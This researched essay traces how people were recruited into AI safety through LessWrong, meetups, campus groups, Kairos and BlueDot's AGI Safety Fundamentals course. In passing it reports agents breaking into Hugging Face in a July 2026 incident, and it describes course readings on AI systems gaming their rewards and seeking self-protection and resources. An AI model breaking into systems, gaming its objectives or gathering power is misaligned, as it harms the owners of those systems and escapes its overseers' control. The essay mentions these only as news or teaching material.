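In 2009 a beginner could write a naive post on LessWrong and learn from twenty replies explaining what was wrong with it. Now a moderator may reject the same post with a link to some reading. This improves the discussion for established users, but the beginner loses the exchange with other people. The open threads make up for some of this because their standard is lower. Much of the patient explaining that commenters used to do now happens elsewhere, mainly in discussion courses and student groups.

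### Meeting other readers

Readers can take all of these steps without meeting in person. In the 2023 census, 60% of respondents had never attended a meetup, 26% had gone once or a few times and 14% went regularly. About 40% had therefore attended at least one, which is high for a website but low for a movement that hopes to change what people do with their careers. Outside meetups, 27% said that in-person contact with the community was part of their everyday lives. Committed readers are overrepresented in the survey, so meetup attendance among all readers is surely much lower.

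Those who do go can form strong ties. About one respondent in six had been in a romantic relationship with somebody they had met through LessWrong. When the organiser asked what would keep people coming back to a rationality practice group, many of the hundred or so answers mentioned friends and company, a welcome for beginners, and a place that was easy to get to. Others wanted to see measurable improvement in their own lives. These motives are close to the solidary incentives that McAdam and his colleagues described in 1988, and few of the answers had anything to do with AI.

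Astral Codex Ten now runs the largest programme of meetups. Twice a year Alexander asks for volunteers and publishes a list of times and places. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists events in more than 180 cities and credits the LessWrong team with helping to organise them. The call for volunteers, *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), warns that attendance has ranged from nobody to over a hundred people, with the largest crowds in big American cities, especially those with universities or technology companies. LessWrong has also held its own meetup month in October. In the comments on the announcement by Raemon, a LessWrong staff member, Screwtape offered to add late entries to the autumn list in the hope of reaching two hundred.

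A twice-yearly event in a bar leads to sustained contact only if some of the people meet again. In Northampton, Massachusetts, a group that formed at the 2018 round of meetups still gathers every other Saturday evening, usually with four to six people. Some are regulars, others come now and then, and a newcomer occasionally turns up, most often during the twice-yearly rounds. A group that small gives each newcomer plenty of attention, but it depends on two or three people to keep scheduling meetings.

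In autumn 2026 Alexander published a similar list for students, with 79 effective altruism (EA) meetups at universities in 15 countries, and he soon added three more. The meetups were about EA rather than AI safety, but many people in AI safety have taken the same route from his blog to a campus group. According to the announcement, newcomers didn't need to have read anything or to think of themselves as effective altruists. Many of the organisers offered food. Several had not yet booked a room, the groups at Columbia and Johns Hopkins were not yet recognised by their universities, and the organiser at Caltech was trying to revive a lapsed group.

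Alexander's practical advice to organisers is to put up a large sign, so that nobody has to ask strangers whether this is the right table, and to have something ready for the first fifteen minutes, when three people are waiting for more to arrive. This doesn't need to be a lecture. Above all, he tells them to collect email addresses, because half the value comes from people who come once "and would come again if they knew when". The student chapters are responsible for what happens at the second and third meetings.

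Readers with more money or enthusiasm can travel to *LessOnline*, a yearly gathering in Berkeley for writers and readers of LessWrong and related blogs. *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025) is by a biologist who had just received a doctorate from Harvard, and who regretted skipping the previous year's event for a biology conference. People at this stage are attractive recruits because they have finished their training but have not quite committed to a career. But anyone who flies across a continent to meet bloggers already cares about the blogs, so the event probably deepens more commitments than it starts.

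### Being noticed by an employer

For a few people, writing on LessWrong led directly to a job. Luke Muehlhauser was a blogger and prolific LessWrong author when MIRI hired him in 2011, and MIRI made him its director before the end of the year. In 2013 Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google who had read the Sequences, worked through the mathematics and computer science textbooks that MIRI recommended to future researchers and posted a review of each on LessWrong. MIRI invited him to a workshop that winter, hired him in 2014 and made him director the following year.

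The reviews were useful to MIRI because they were hard to fake. They showed how quickly Soares learned difficult material, whether he noticed what he hadn't understood, and whether he would keep going for months without a teacher. A degree certificate is weaker evidence of any of these. A small employer with no recruitment department could read the reviews for free, and Soares could write them without anyone's permission.

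The method favours people who write fluent English and enjoy doing it in public, and it suited MIRI's research, which was largely reasoning on paper. It is a much poorer test of people whose talent is running large experiments, and it doesn't help people whose employers forbid them to publish. It is also unclear from two successes how many others wrote for years without an offer. Soares was able and determined before he posted anything, so LessWrong may have done little more than make him visible, though that is still useful when the employer is tiny and the candidate works in another industry.

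Job advertisements reach even readers who never write anything. In September 2026, Alexander told his readers about a new institute that hoped to hire between ten and thirty mathematicians for AI safety by January, and about a funder offering up to $2 million to people with an idea for a new organisation. He advised others to consult 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, or to attend a local meetup to find people who shared their concern. When LessWrong began, there were hardly any such jobs. A reader in 2026 can read an essay and apply for a job the same afternoon, without first spending years commenting.

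Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group while he worked at Stripe, the payments company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, he recalled "various writings you could find online that were very cool thought experiments". He said he ran a weekly group at Stripe to discuss such things, at a time when he was thinking a great deal about AI safety, but he didn't mention LessWrong. The report may well be right, since much of the writing on AI safety available online before 2015 was on LessWrong or by people connected with it.

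Brockman had been interested in AI since reading Alan Turing as a young programmer, and by the early 2010s he kept seeing news of deep learning on a technology forum. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions. These led him back to some of his smartest friends from college, which he told Stratechery he took as a very strong sign. When he decided to leave Stripe, his boss sent him to Sam Altman for advice, and he and Altman discovered that they both wanted to work on AI. Brockman found the ideas through reading, but friends and colleagues were involved each time he had to make a decision, as McAdam's work on the Mississippi volunteers would suggest.

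Brockman went on to build the technology that the thought experiments warned about. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky also inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, and helped to connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Readers could take from Yudkowsky the belief that superhuman AI was possible and enormously important without sharing his conclusion that almost nobody should build it. His writings were very good at exposing readers to his ideas but did not reliably persuade them of that conclusion.

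### The community as a way of producing knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton University, and four colleagues have given the most developed outside account of how these parts fit together. They use the concept of an epistemic culture, sociologists of science's term for the habits and tools by which a group decides what it knows, to ask how social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain the AI safety community. They describe four sites of activity in detail: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people from EA, the study of threats to human survival and work on AI have merged into a single community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) also announced a second project by members of the group, on the working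 practices of people in AI alignment.

Ahmed and her colleagues' central claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a LessWrong post written to make an argument could also introduce strangers to the topic, give beginners an example of good argument and help its author get noticed by employers. Some of those strangers might learn to write in the same way, and their posts would attract others. The group's idea of good work would spread as its membership grew, and the new members would then judge later work. Ahmed and her colleagues think this matters because community members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and their claims influence public debate. They add that money sped up the process, especially the grants that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation made in 2022 before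 his exchange collapsed.

The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She joins the student group before she finds the forums, whereas most of the LessWrong census respondents had found the site by reading. Both orders surely occur, but the study does not count either, because it describes the parts of the community and does not follow individuals through them.

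The study's weakness is that it doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Physicists also train their students to recognise good physics, hire them, and let them review one another's papers. A loop between recruitment and knowledge shows only that AI safety has become a field. Showing that the loop distorts the field's conclusions would require evidence that AI safety is less open to outside criticism than other fields are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a charge of that kind, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study to criticise the field's assumptions.

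The charge has some merit. A journal editor can send a paper to a hostile reviewer, but LessWrong's voters all chose to be there, and the votes that count most come from users whom earlier voters liked. But the site also lets an outsider publish an objection directly under an author's text the same day, which few journals allow. Outsiders may not use that freedom, though, and after 2023 a moderator has to approve a newcomer's first objection.

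Somebody posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The post received three comments, none of which discussed whether the study's claim was true. The first commenter found the introduction hard to follow and could not work out its main point. The poster replied that the paper was not theirs and that they had only thought it would interest people there. The third comment recommended reformatting abstracts to make them easier to read.

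## How did student chapters recruit on campus?

Most readers found LessWrong through something they already enjoyed. An EA chapter can also reach students who have never come across the subject, because a university brings together thousands of people who live near one another, have free evenings and must soon choose a career. A few students typically run each chapter, with advice and support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that promotes the movement.

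### An EA chapter's year

The academic year begins with the activities fair, where student societies set up stalls for new arrivals. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Tabling guide and club fairs* (2023) recommends the fair because no other event brings so many students past one table. *Optimizing activities fairs* adds that it is one of the few times when all the new students will give a society their contact details, and that most chapters prepare too little for it. In autumn 2019, just after Kuhan Jeyapragasan took over Stanford's chapter, the fair fell on the same day as a talk by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. The chapter used flyers and cardboard signs to send people to the talk.

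Organisers then try to get the people on their mailing list into an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small-group discussions that students run for other students. UChicago EA's *Introductory Fellowship* lasts six weeks. Three to five students meet a facilitator for an hour a week, after an hour or two of reading or videos. Effective Altruism UW–Madison's *Introductory Programs* page describes a similar seven-week version. *Your first event*, a guide for new organisers, notes that one burst of advertising fills about eight weeks of meetings, whereas organisers have to advertise each talk separately. The fellowship also gives the chapter the sustained contact that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs, since the same few people meet every week.

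Group size seems to matter. Stanford's chapter first put 15 to 20 students into one weekly discussion with free catering, and only one became more involved, mainly through a friendship with a committee member. The organisers then switched to groups of two to five. After that, five to ten students a term said they wanted to do more, and one to three became committed organisers. The chapter was growing quickly in other ways at the time, and Jeyapragasan was working on it about 40 hours a week, so smaller groups may not explain the whole difference.

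Most students who start a fellowship drift away. One organiser estimated that 2% to 10% stay engaged with EA, and tried teaching the same material to five newcomers on a four-day retreat. *University Groups Should Run Socials* describes another chapter that held its fellowship and weekly social in a single two-hour block, so newcomers could count on finding at least ten people there. The organisers thought they lost about a quarter of their fellows because the time was fixed, but some of those students joined the next term.

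Chapters have recently begun recruiting before the autumn fair. Yale's chapter ran an online summer fellowship in 2025 and started the next academic year with better attendance than many other chapters. Princeton's chapter attracted over 130 sign-ups to its own version for summer 2026, which ten facilitators taught in 14 groups. Such courses work best with students about to start university, who want to make friends and have no existing ties on campus, as sociologists who stress structural availability would expect.

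After a few weeks the organisers know who is keen. They invite those students to a meal or a walk and ask what they want to do after they graduate. Stanford's members also ate lunch together at the same table and time each day, so newcomers could join without an invitation. Later in the year, the keenest members go on a weekend retreat together, often with people who already work on the problems they have been reading about. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs online groups for students whose university has no fellowship, but its *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning* suggests that people from the same university take part together.

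Most students have little money to donate, and chapters found that they responded better to talk about careers than about donations. Organisers therefore refer members to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career guides and a jobs board and advises people individually. It has long ranked AI risk among the most pressing problems, so a student who came to a stall to ask about malaria nets could end the year applying for work on AI.

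Jeyapragasan was planning to study medicine when he searched online for the careers with the most impact and found the 80,000 Hours website, he told the organisation in a 2022 interview. It convinced him almost at once. He went to a few meetings of Stanford's chapter, felt intimidated by how much the others knew, and stayed away for about three years. The meetings were also on Sunday afternoons, when he usually had homework due the next day. In 2019 he went to a CEA retreat for organisers because another member had dropped out. He learned there that CEA paid students to run chapters, and he applied. Reading had persuaded him, but he began to take part only after he had met other organisers and had a paid role.

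### How Stanford got an institute

In spring 2019 two Stanford professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, began teaching a course called Preventing Human Extinction. Luby was an epidemiologist, and Edwards directed the university's programme in science, technology and society. The course covered nuclear war, climate change, plagues and uncontrollable AI, and had about 100 students by its second year.

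The number of students surprised Luby. He told the *Stanford Daily*, the student newspaper, that someone from effective altruism (EA), "maybe Kuhan", then contacted the two professors. So did Open Philanthropy, a foundation already among the largest funders of EA and AI safety. When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) opened in May 2020, Veit reported in the same newspaper that Jeyapragasan had connected the professors with the foundation's funding. SERI offered $7,500 each for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal, and more of them chose climate change than any other subject.

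SERI belongs to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. By 2022 Stanford employed Jeyapragasan as SERI's programme director and only full-time employee. SERI was about to run its third summer research fellowship and had held two online conferences, one of which attracted over 1,000 people. It had also helped to inspire a similar initiative at Cambridge.

Student societies rarely obtain anything like this. SERI had professors who would stay after the students graduated, a payroll, and a course that counted towards a degree. In Frickel and Gross's theory, these advantages make university departments good recruiting grounds. The professors, however, had designed their course before the chapter approached them. The students found them a funder and then did much of the work, but a chapter at a university without a professor like Luby or Edwards could not easily have done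 the same.

### Why AI safety groups separated from EA

Some EA chapters also ran courses on AI safety itself. In spring 2022 the chapter at Georgia Tech, which was less than a year old, ran one for 33 students. About 30 of them had no previous involvement with the chapter, and by the organisers' count about 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The course attracted computing students who were curious about machine learning, few of whom would have expected an effective altruism group to offer anything for them. A group with "AI" in its name could reach such students without first getting them interested in charity or moral philosophy.

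Such groups multiplied during 2022. That summer, one organiser knew of about 16 universities where students ran substantial activities on AI safety. By November the organiser knew of about 30, although many of these groups were still EA chapters. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* describes how students founded a technical group in January 2022 and launched it as part of an existing AI society. AI safety groups had therefore begun to separate from EA before Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November. The collapse may have sped this up, since he had been one of EA's main donors and organisers later mentioned EA's reputation as a reason to keep their distance.

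The growth at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the best documented. At the start of autumn 2022, about 15 students from the two universities met once a week to read research papers. Three months later they had an organisation at each university. More than 230 people had applied to their introductory course, about 130 had enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published at the end of that term, describes how the organisers did this.

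Student chapters presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem, though also as an important one. They advertised in the mailing lists and chat channels of advanced mathematics and computing classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends, often people they already did problem sets with. EA chapters usually begin by asking how to do the most good, which leads some members to AI. At Harvard and MIT, by contrast, students could start with the machine learning and think about the moral argument later.

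All but one of the reading group facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. The organisers adapted the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, changing it from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings. Students did all the reading during the meeting, while they ate. The organisers thought this improved comprehension and discussion, because it kept students from skimming the text on the way there. When a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, the organisers replaced it before the other groups met.

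The Harvard group had an office, where members worked and socialised with newcomers. The two groups held two retreats for 85 people, with guests from AI companies and research organisations. Several students at each retreat said they had become much more likely to seek work in the field. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on these activities. Few student societies could match that, and the organisers advised smaller groups to run one or two programmes well before adding more.

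The MIT group lost many more of its participants than the Harvard group did. Its organisers suggested this might be because it had no office, started later in the term, and had fewer groups of friends taking part together. They also wondered whether MIT students disliked reading groups. Research on social movements gives reason to suspect the shortage of friends taking part together, but the two groups differed in all these ways at once, so the figures can't show which difference was responsible.

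The organisers also regretted putting the most popular technical material in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many students had left, and doing too little for members who already knew the basics. A student who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California replied that its members had preferred coding exercises to the conceptual readings. Many of them, however, still did not believe that advanced AI threatened human survival. Technical material can attract capable students, but organisers may still have to persuade them of the risk later.

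### What other organisers reported

By 2024, about 70 universities had an AI safety group. That summer, organisers from 13 of them compared their experiences through a video call, written accounts and a workshop, where around 15 people voted on a list of claims, some splitting their votes.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the reading during the session | 9 | 2 |
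| An introductory course should accept fewer than half its applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risks openly | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if that sounds gloomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| A beginners' course should include practical work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| It is fine to share social events with the campus EA chapter | 3.5 | 9 |
| Talent matters more than motivation when choosing participants | 3 | 9 |

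The organisers wanted new members to know what the group was about, but most did not want to start with their most pessimistic forecasts. The vote on truthfulness is hard to interpret because the claim combined honesty with pessimism, and a person could favour one without the other. Organisers disagreed about whether to keep a deliberate distance from EA. Some feared that each group would put off the other's potential members, while others valued the motivation that EA gave people. They agreed that good food, frequent social events and access to university mailing lists all helped.

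They described these opinions as early guesses, which seems right. Everyone who voted was running a group or planning one, and organisers whose groups had collapsed were unlikely to attend. Nobody had tested most of the claims, for example by having some students do the readings at home and others do them in the room.

Two final-year students founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2024 after attending a three-day workshop in California. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh report that they had hoped to get one to three people excited about the subject, but more than 50 came to their launch. They received 58 applications for their first introductory course and accepted 32. Free dinner was probably part of the appeal, because clubs at UBC rarely provide meals.

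Josh had expected that many students had given little thought to their careers and would change direction once they heard strong arguments about AI risk. At the first and last sessions of the course, he asked participants to rate how far they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69 on a five-point scale, but 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second. The whole increase could be a selection effect. If the 16 were among the original 22 and none of them changed their minds, the average would still have risen by that much if the six who left had averaged about 2.7 at the start.

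About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders think the group helped cause at least some of those decisions. Attempts to move people beyond discussion went badly. Nobody completed an optional project during the mid-term break, and a one-day project event in the week before final exams attracted two people. Josh suggested that jobs in the field seemed out of reach from Vancouver, which has no major AI safety organisation. He noted that groups elsewhere had well-placed alumni whom new members could imagine becoming. He also suggested that people often need months or years to absorb the argument.

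The founders also regretted defining AI safety so broadly at the start that it included bias, deepfakes and misinformation. People worried about those problems came to outnumber the people worried about extinction, and wanted to spend more time on present-day harms. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, where a supportive academic advertised a new group by email, one regular participant was a physics professor who had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found that the subject was much larger than she had thought.

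### Money and mentors

For several years, Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship was a main source of money for these groups. It supported the group at UBC, whose founders spent most of their budget on food. In 2024 a smaller organisation, Kairos, began giving new organisers regular advice from people who had done the job, which Open Philanthropy mostly did not provide. Kairos' *Fieldbuilder Support Program* paired each of them with an experienced organiser for at least three weeks before term and reached people at more than 35 universities.

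In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its fund for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it still thought highly of student organisers but that Kairos could support them more actively. It had already passed its EA chapters to CEA. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, and kept funding at about the same level.

Pathfinder lasts a full semester, according to Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* (2026). It pays for a group's expenses, such as computing and pizza, and graduate students can also apply for a stipend. Fellows get a mentor, workshops on skills such as facilitating discussions, and contact with other organisers, so a student who runs a group alone can ask somebody how to recruit facilitators or what to do when half the participants stop coming.

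The number of organisers in the programme has grown from 15 a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given Kairos $50 million for two years. Part of this will pay for a student groups team, with regional organisers who each look after several groups. The groups now have support from a larger staff, but much of their money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

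Kairos has also counted around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. That total includes people from a large mentored research programme, so it is unclear how many came through student groups. Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 would not have got these jobs without it, partly because many had been through no other organisation's programmes. Their lack of other programmes is weak evidence, since students who would have found another way in may have tried Kairos first.

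Recent news has made recruitment easier. Many applicants to programmes like these now mention Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events seem to work like the moral shocks that Jasper and Poulsen found among animal rights activists. Kairos has received more strong applications as a result, but weak ones have increased faster.

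### Losing leaders and missing universities

Student groups lose between a quarter and a third of their members every year, as Rob Wiblin remarked when he interviewed Jeyapragasan. Their leaders are often final-year students. Before 2019, one person did nearly all the organising for Stanford's chapter. Former organisers at Yale advised other chapters not to choose a sole president who was about to graduate. The UBC founders knew from the start that they had a year to find successors, but still found it difficult.

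In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of Oxford's group describes how successfully recruiting technical students who wanted to do research left it short of organisers. When the group needed a new leader, nearly everyone thought research was more interesting and more prestigious than organising. The leader took over largely because nobody else seemed willing to, and felt overstretched for most of the year. Other members did excellent work on projects they liked, but nobody wanted to put up posters or keep attendance lists, so the leader did those jobs too.

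The leader also kept the previous year's plan without much scrutiny, assuming that smarter people had worked it out. Few people had tried anything else, and the group's founders had added a note to their published model saying that they no longer endorsed all of it. The talks took a lot of effort, and the keenest members preferred social events without them. New leaders can easily take over a programme without learning the reasons for it, especially when the people who knew those reasons have graduated.

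Starting a career quickly can make this worse. Kairos estimates that the most promising people in its programmes now begin to have an impact within five to nine months, compared with the one to three years it once expected. Some have left university to work on AI safety. These quick starts are successes for the field, but a group loses its leader early when its leader is one of these people.

Most American students who might join an AI safety group have none on their campus. In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Even among the top 30, about 200,000 students attended a university without one. The initiative's list of priority universities includes Duke, Pennsylvania, Howard and Spelman. It also includes the University of Southern California, where students started a group in 2022, and New York University, whose EA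 chapter ran AI safety activities that year. These two cases suggest that AI safety activity on a campus can end within four years.

Groups also differ in whom they help. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organisers who expect very capable AI soon to favour graduate students and skilled researchers, who could contribute within two or three years. Those people are hard to attract at universities where no graduate students are already involved. In the discussion of *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a review of a year's work at Georgia Tech, one commenter argued instead that a group could do most good by giving talented first-year students their first research experience, since larger programmes would probably reject them. This might save such a student a year, though the commenter thought the full path to a good research organisation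 would still take three years or more.

The initiative's founders, who had started student groups themselves, reasoned that a new group usually depends on a rare kind of student, one who knows about AI safety at a university where nobody teaches it, knows that programmes such as Pathfinder exist, and is willing to become the AI safety person on campus, often alone and while studying for a degree. They thought that many more students could start a group but had never considered it or did not know that help was available. They justify the effort partly by citing a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

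The initiative uses money from Kairos to search social media, online forums and personal networks for such students. It holds a 20-minute call to check whether a candidate shares its aims, knows enough about the subject, takes initiative and has the time. It then helps the candidate find co-founders, build a website, plan the first term and apply to Pathfinder. It may also send experienced organisers, or volunteers from other universities, to do some of the early work for promising groups.

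The initiative's extra help should make a group less dependent on a lone founder, particularly if she starts with two or three colleagues. It will do less about turnover, because it is due to end after the first autumn. The group will then have to find its next leaders with whatever support Pathfinder and the planned regional organisers can give. The initiative looks for founders at selective American universities, so it will do little for students outside the United States. Its first groups were due to start in autumn 2026, and none has yet had to replace its founders.

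## What did the AGI Safety Fundamentals course add to a reading list?

Until about 2020, people who asked how to start learning about AI safety were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to a researcher. The forum's posts weren't arranged for teaching, and beginners couldn't tell the important ones from the half-finished ones. Researchers didn't have time to explain the basics to everyone who asked, and less confident people didn't ask.

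Jamie Bernardi's reading group in Cambridge, which discussed technical papers, had the same problem on a small scale. Many newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, wanted to prepare newcomers first. He and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, put together a course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They called it AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

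Erwan tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge. When the pandemic disrupted his plans for a larger version there, he opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied. Effective altruists had been telling one another for years that AI safety mattered, but had given those who were convinced little to do next.

Some people already in the field thought the course unnecessary because they had worked through the sources alone and believed any serious person would do the same. The organisers agreed that such people were likely to make good researchers, but said that even they wasted time finding out what to read and might miss the best work. Others worried that teaching people about AGI would inspire some of them to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that a small course could add little to the publicity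 AGI was getting after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Most participants had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety when they applied. The course reached people who were interested in the subject but did not know how to continue.

### Eight weeks of readings and a project

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) set out the course week by week. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the first full week covered what AGI would be and when it might arrive. In the second week, participants read about AI systems that had found ways to score highly without doing the intended task. They then read an argument that a system trained with the right rewards could still learn the wrong goal, and a chapter by Nick Bostrom arguing that almost any goal would give a powerful system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The third week covered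 how such systems might cause a catastrophe.

The next two weeks covered possible remedies, such as training a system on human feedback or having AIs debate each other so that a person can judge their claims more easily. The sixth week covered attempts to understand what happens inside neural networks, along with MIRI's mathematical approach, and the seventh covered governance. This order follows an argument from danger to solutions, so a participant who rejected the second week's conclusion would have had less reason to care about the later weeks.

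Ngo estimated that the required reading took about two hours a week. Participants also chose one of two exercises, then met by video call for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. The organisers grouped people by how much they already knew about machine learning and safety, which addressed the problem in Bernardi's reading group. After the last reading, participants had several weeks to work on a project of their choice and present it. Ngo hoped this would take them beyond discussing other people's ideas.

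Facilitators received $1,000 for two to three hours of work a week over eight weeks. Former participants often returned to lead groups of their own. They could remember which readings had confused them, and leading a group kept them in touch with the subject for another two months.

The organisers put the completion rate at 75% to 80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. The groups probably explain part of the difference, because anyone who skipped a week had to face the same four people at the next call. But the comparison exaggerates the groups' effect, because participants had applied and been selected, while anyone can enrol in an open course in a minute.

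### The same syllabus in many places

Ngo published the readings, exercises and discussion prompts for anyone to use. In the curriculum document, he invited people to follow it alone or in a group, and he offered solo readers a place in the course's online chat community. A student could now run a course for a few interested friends without designing one.

Many groups reused the Cambridge syllabus. One group's *Technical AI Safety Reading List* opened with a note giving "all credit" to it. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was recommending the alignment curriculum and its companion on governance to organisers, along with a version that participants could read during a two-hour meeting. AISIG, a local AI safety group, ran eight-week courses in person and gave those who finished a free book and a certificate.

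MIT's AI safety student group adapted the course in 2022 and still uses the name. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week course taught in small sections, with no work outside the meetings. Its early topics still range from the prospects for advanced AI to the two ways a system's goals may go wrong. The format has also spread to other subjects. *Better Futures Fellowship* advertises five weeks of facilitated discussion based on research by William MacAskill and his colleagues, followed by a four-week project. Its organisers had already run eleven rounds of AI safety courses for more than 1,000 people.

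The course gave students in different countries the same core readings in roughly the same order, as the Sequences had, but it was far shorter and had many authors. Two students who had never met could arrive at a retreat already knowing what the other meant by "inner alignment", the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The organisers also say that people regularly told them the course had raised the level of conversation at job interviews. This is secondhand and comes from an interested party, but it is plausible, since applicants who already share a vocabulary don't need the basic terms explained.

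### Growth, and shorter courses

The Cambridge team founded BlueDot Impact in 2022. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* invited applications for a round starting in February 2023, to be run by the same team under the new name. BlueDot is still the main online provider of introductory AI safety courses, and its courses are free.

The course's early growth depended on a lot of manual work. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, two staff members spent two weeks assessing that year's applications, and one spent three months full-time on logistics. Staff often didn't know who had attended a session, and they couldn't find enough facilitators, so they messaged acquaintances at the last minute to ask for names. Software later took over most of this work and reduced the logistics of a course to about a fifth of one person's time. Staff can now see which groups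 have poor attendance, break them up, and move the remaining members to livelier ones.

By 2024 the alignment course took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, including the project. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) compares the March and June rounds. Attendance at the eighth session was slightly lower in the June round, perhaps because BlueDot had added a week to the course. But more participants completed projects, and BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, up from 42%.

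BlueDot then rebuilt its courses. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even specialists. BlueDot's staff interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety and decided that its courses covered too little. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) compares the new plan to a nuclear reactor, which has several independent safeguards in case one fails. Society would likewise need people who could prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous abilities, keep dangerous systems under control, withstand attacks and adapt to economic change. A course about alignment research could not prepare biosecurity specialists, treaty negotiators and economists for those jobs.

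The speed of AI progress was also an argument for shorter courses. BlueDot Impact advertised its five-day course, *Intro to Transformative AI*, to people who wanted to learn quickly because the risks were changing so fast. In 2025 BlueDot was filling 20 places at a time and accepting applications continuously. Its main entry course is now *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, less than half the time the twelve-week course required. Groups have grown to about eight people.

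| Year or round | Applications, places, completion and cost |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 230 applications for the first online round; about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest cohort by October |
| 2022 | 450 applications and 342 offers, at about £440 a student |
| March 2024 | 71% attended the eighth session and 36% completed a project |
| June 2024 | 67% attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project |
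| 2025 | About 5,000 people trained in all subjects since BlueDot began |
| 2026 | More than 10,000 people trained; BlueDot rejects over half of applicants to *AGI Strategy* |

The figure for 2026 comes from BlueDot Impact's course page *Technical AI Safety*, which also says that "100s" of those people now work on making AI go well. In 2025 BlueDot claimed that about 1,000 of its graduates were in "high-impact jobs". That number is very unlikely to have fallen by several hundred while BlueDot's total doubled, so the two claims probably use different definitions. The 2025 claim also covers biosecurity and policy. Neither claim separates people who changed jobs after a course from people who already had such a job when they applied.

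Five days of discussion is hardly sustained contact in Frickel and Gross's sense. The five-week version comes closer, but most participants now have to form any lasting relationships after the course, through BlueDot's network of former participants or a later course.

### What happened to the class of 2022

Articles about BlueDot often repeat that 37% of its 2022 alignment students now work full-time in AI safety. The figure comes from BlueDot's own review of that year. Staff read the CVs and career plans from people's applications. About two years later, they searched online for signs that the same people were doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent them a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time in the field, out of the 342 to whom BlueDot had offered places. That is 36%, so the published percentage is slightly too high.

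| Situation when they applied | Working in AI safety about two years later | Share of the 342 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 5% |
| Planning to enter the field | 85 | 25% |
| No stated interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |

About five in six of the 123 were already in the field or hoping to enter it. BlueDot claims to have recruited only the remaining 20, and believes most of them would otherwise be working on something else. It says the course helped another 85 find useful jobs sooner and do them better, and bases this on their survey answers.

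The career plans people gave on their application forms are imperfect evidence of what they would have done without the course. Applicants wanted a place, so they had a reason to sound committed. Some of the 85 may have been only mildly curious, in which case the course persuaded more people than BlueDot counted. But ChatGPT came out during the two years in question and AI safety became much better known, so some of the 20 might have entered the field because of the news, even without the course.

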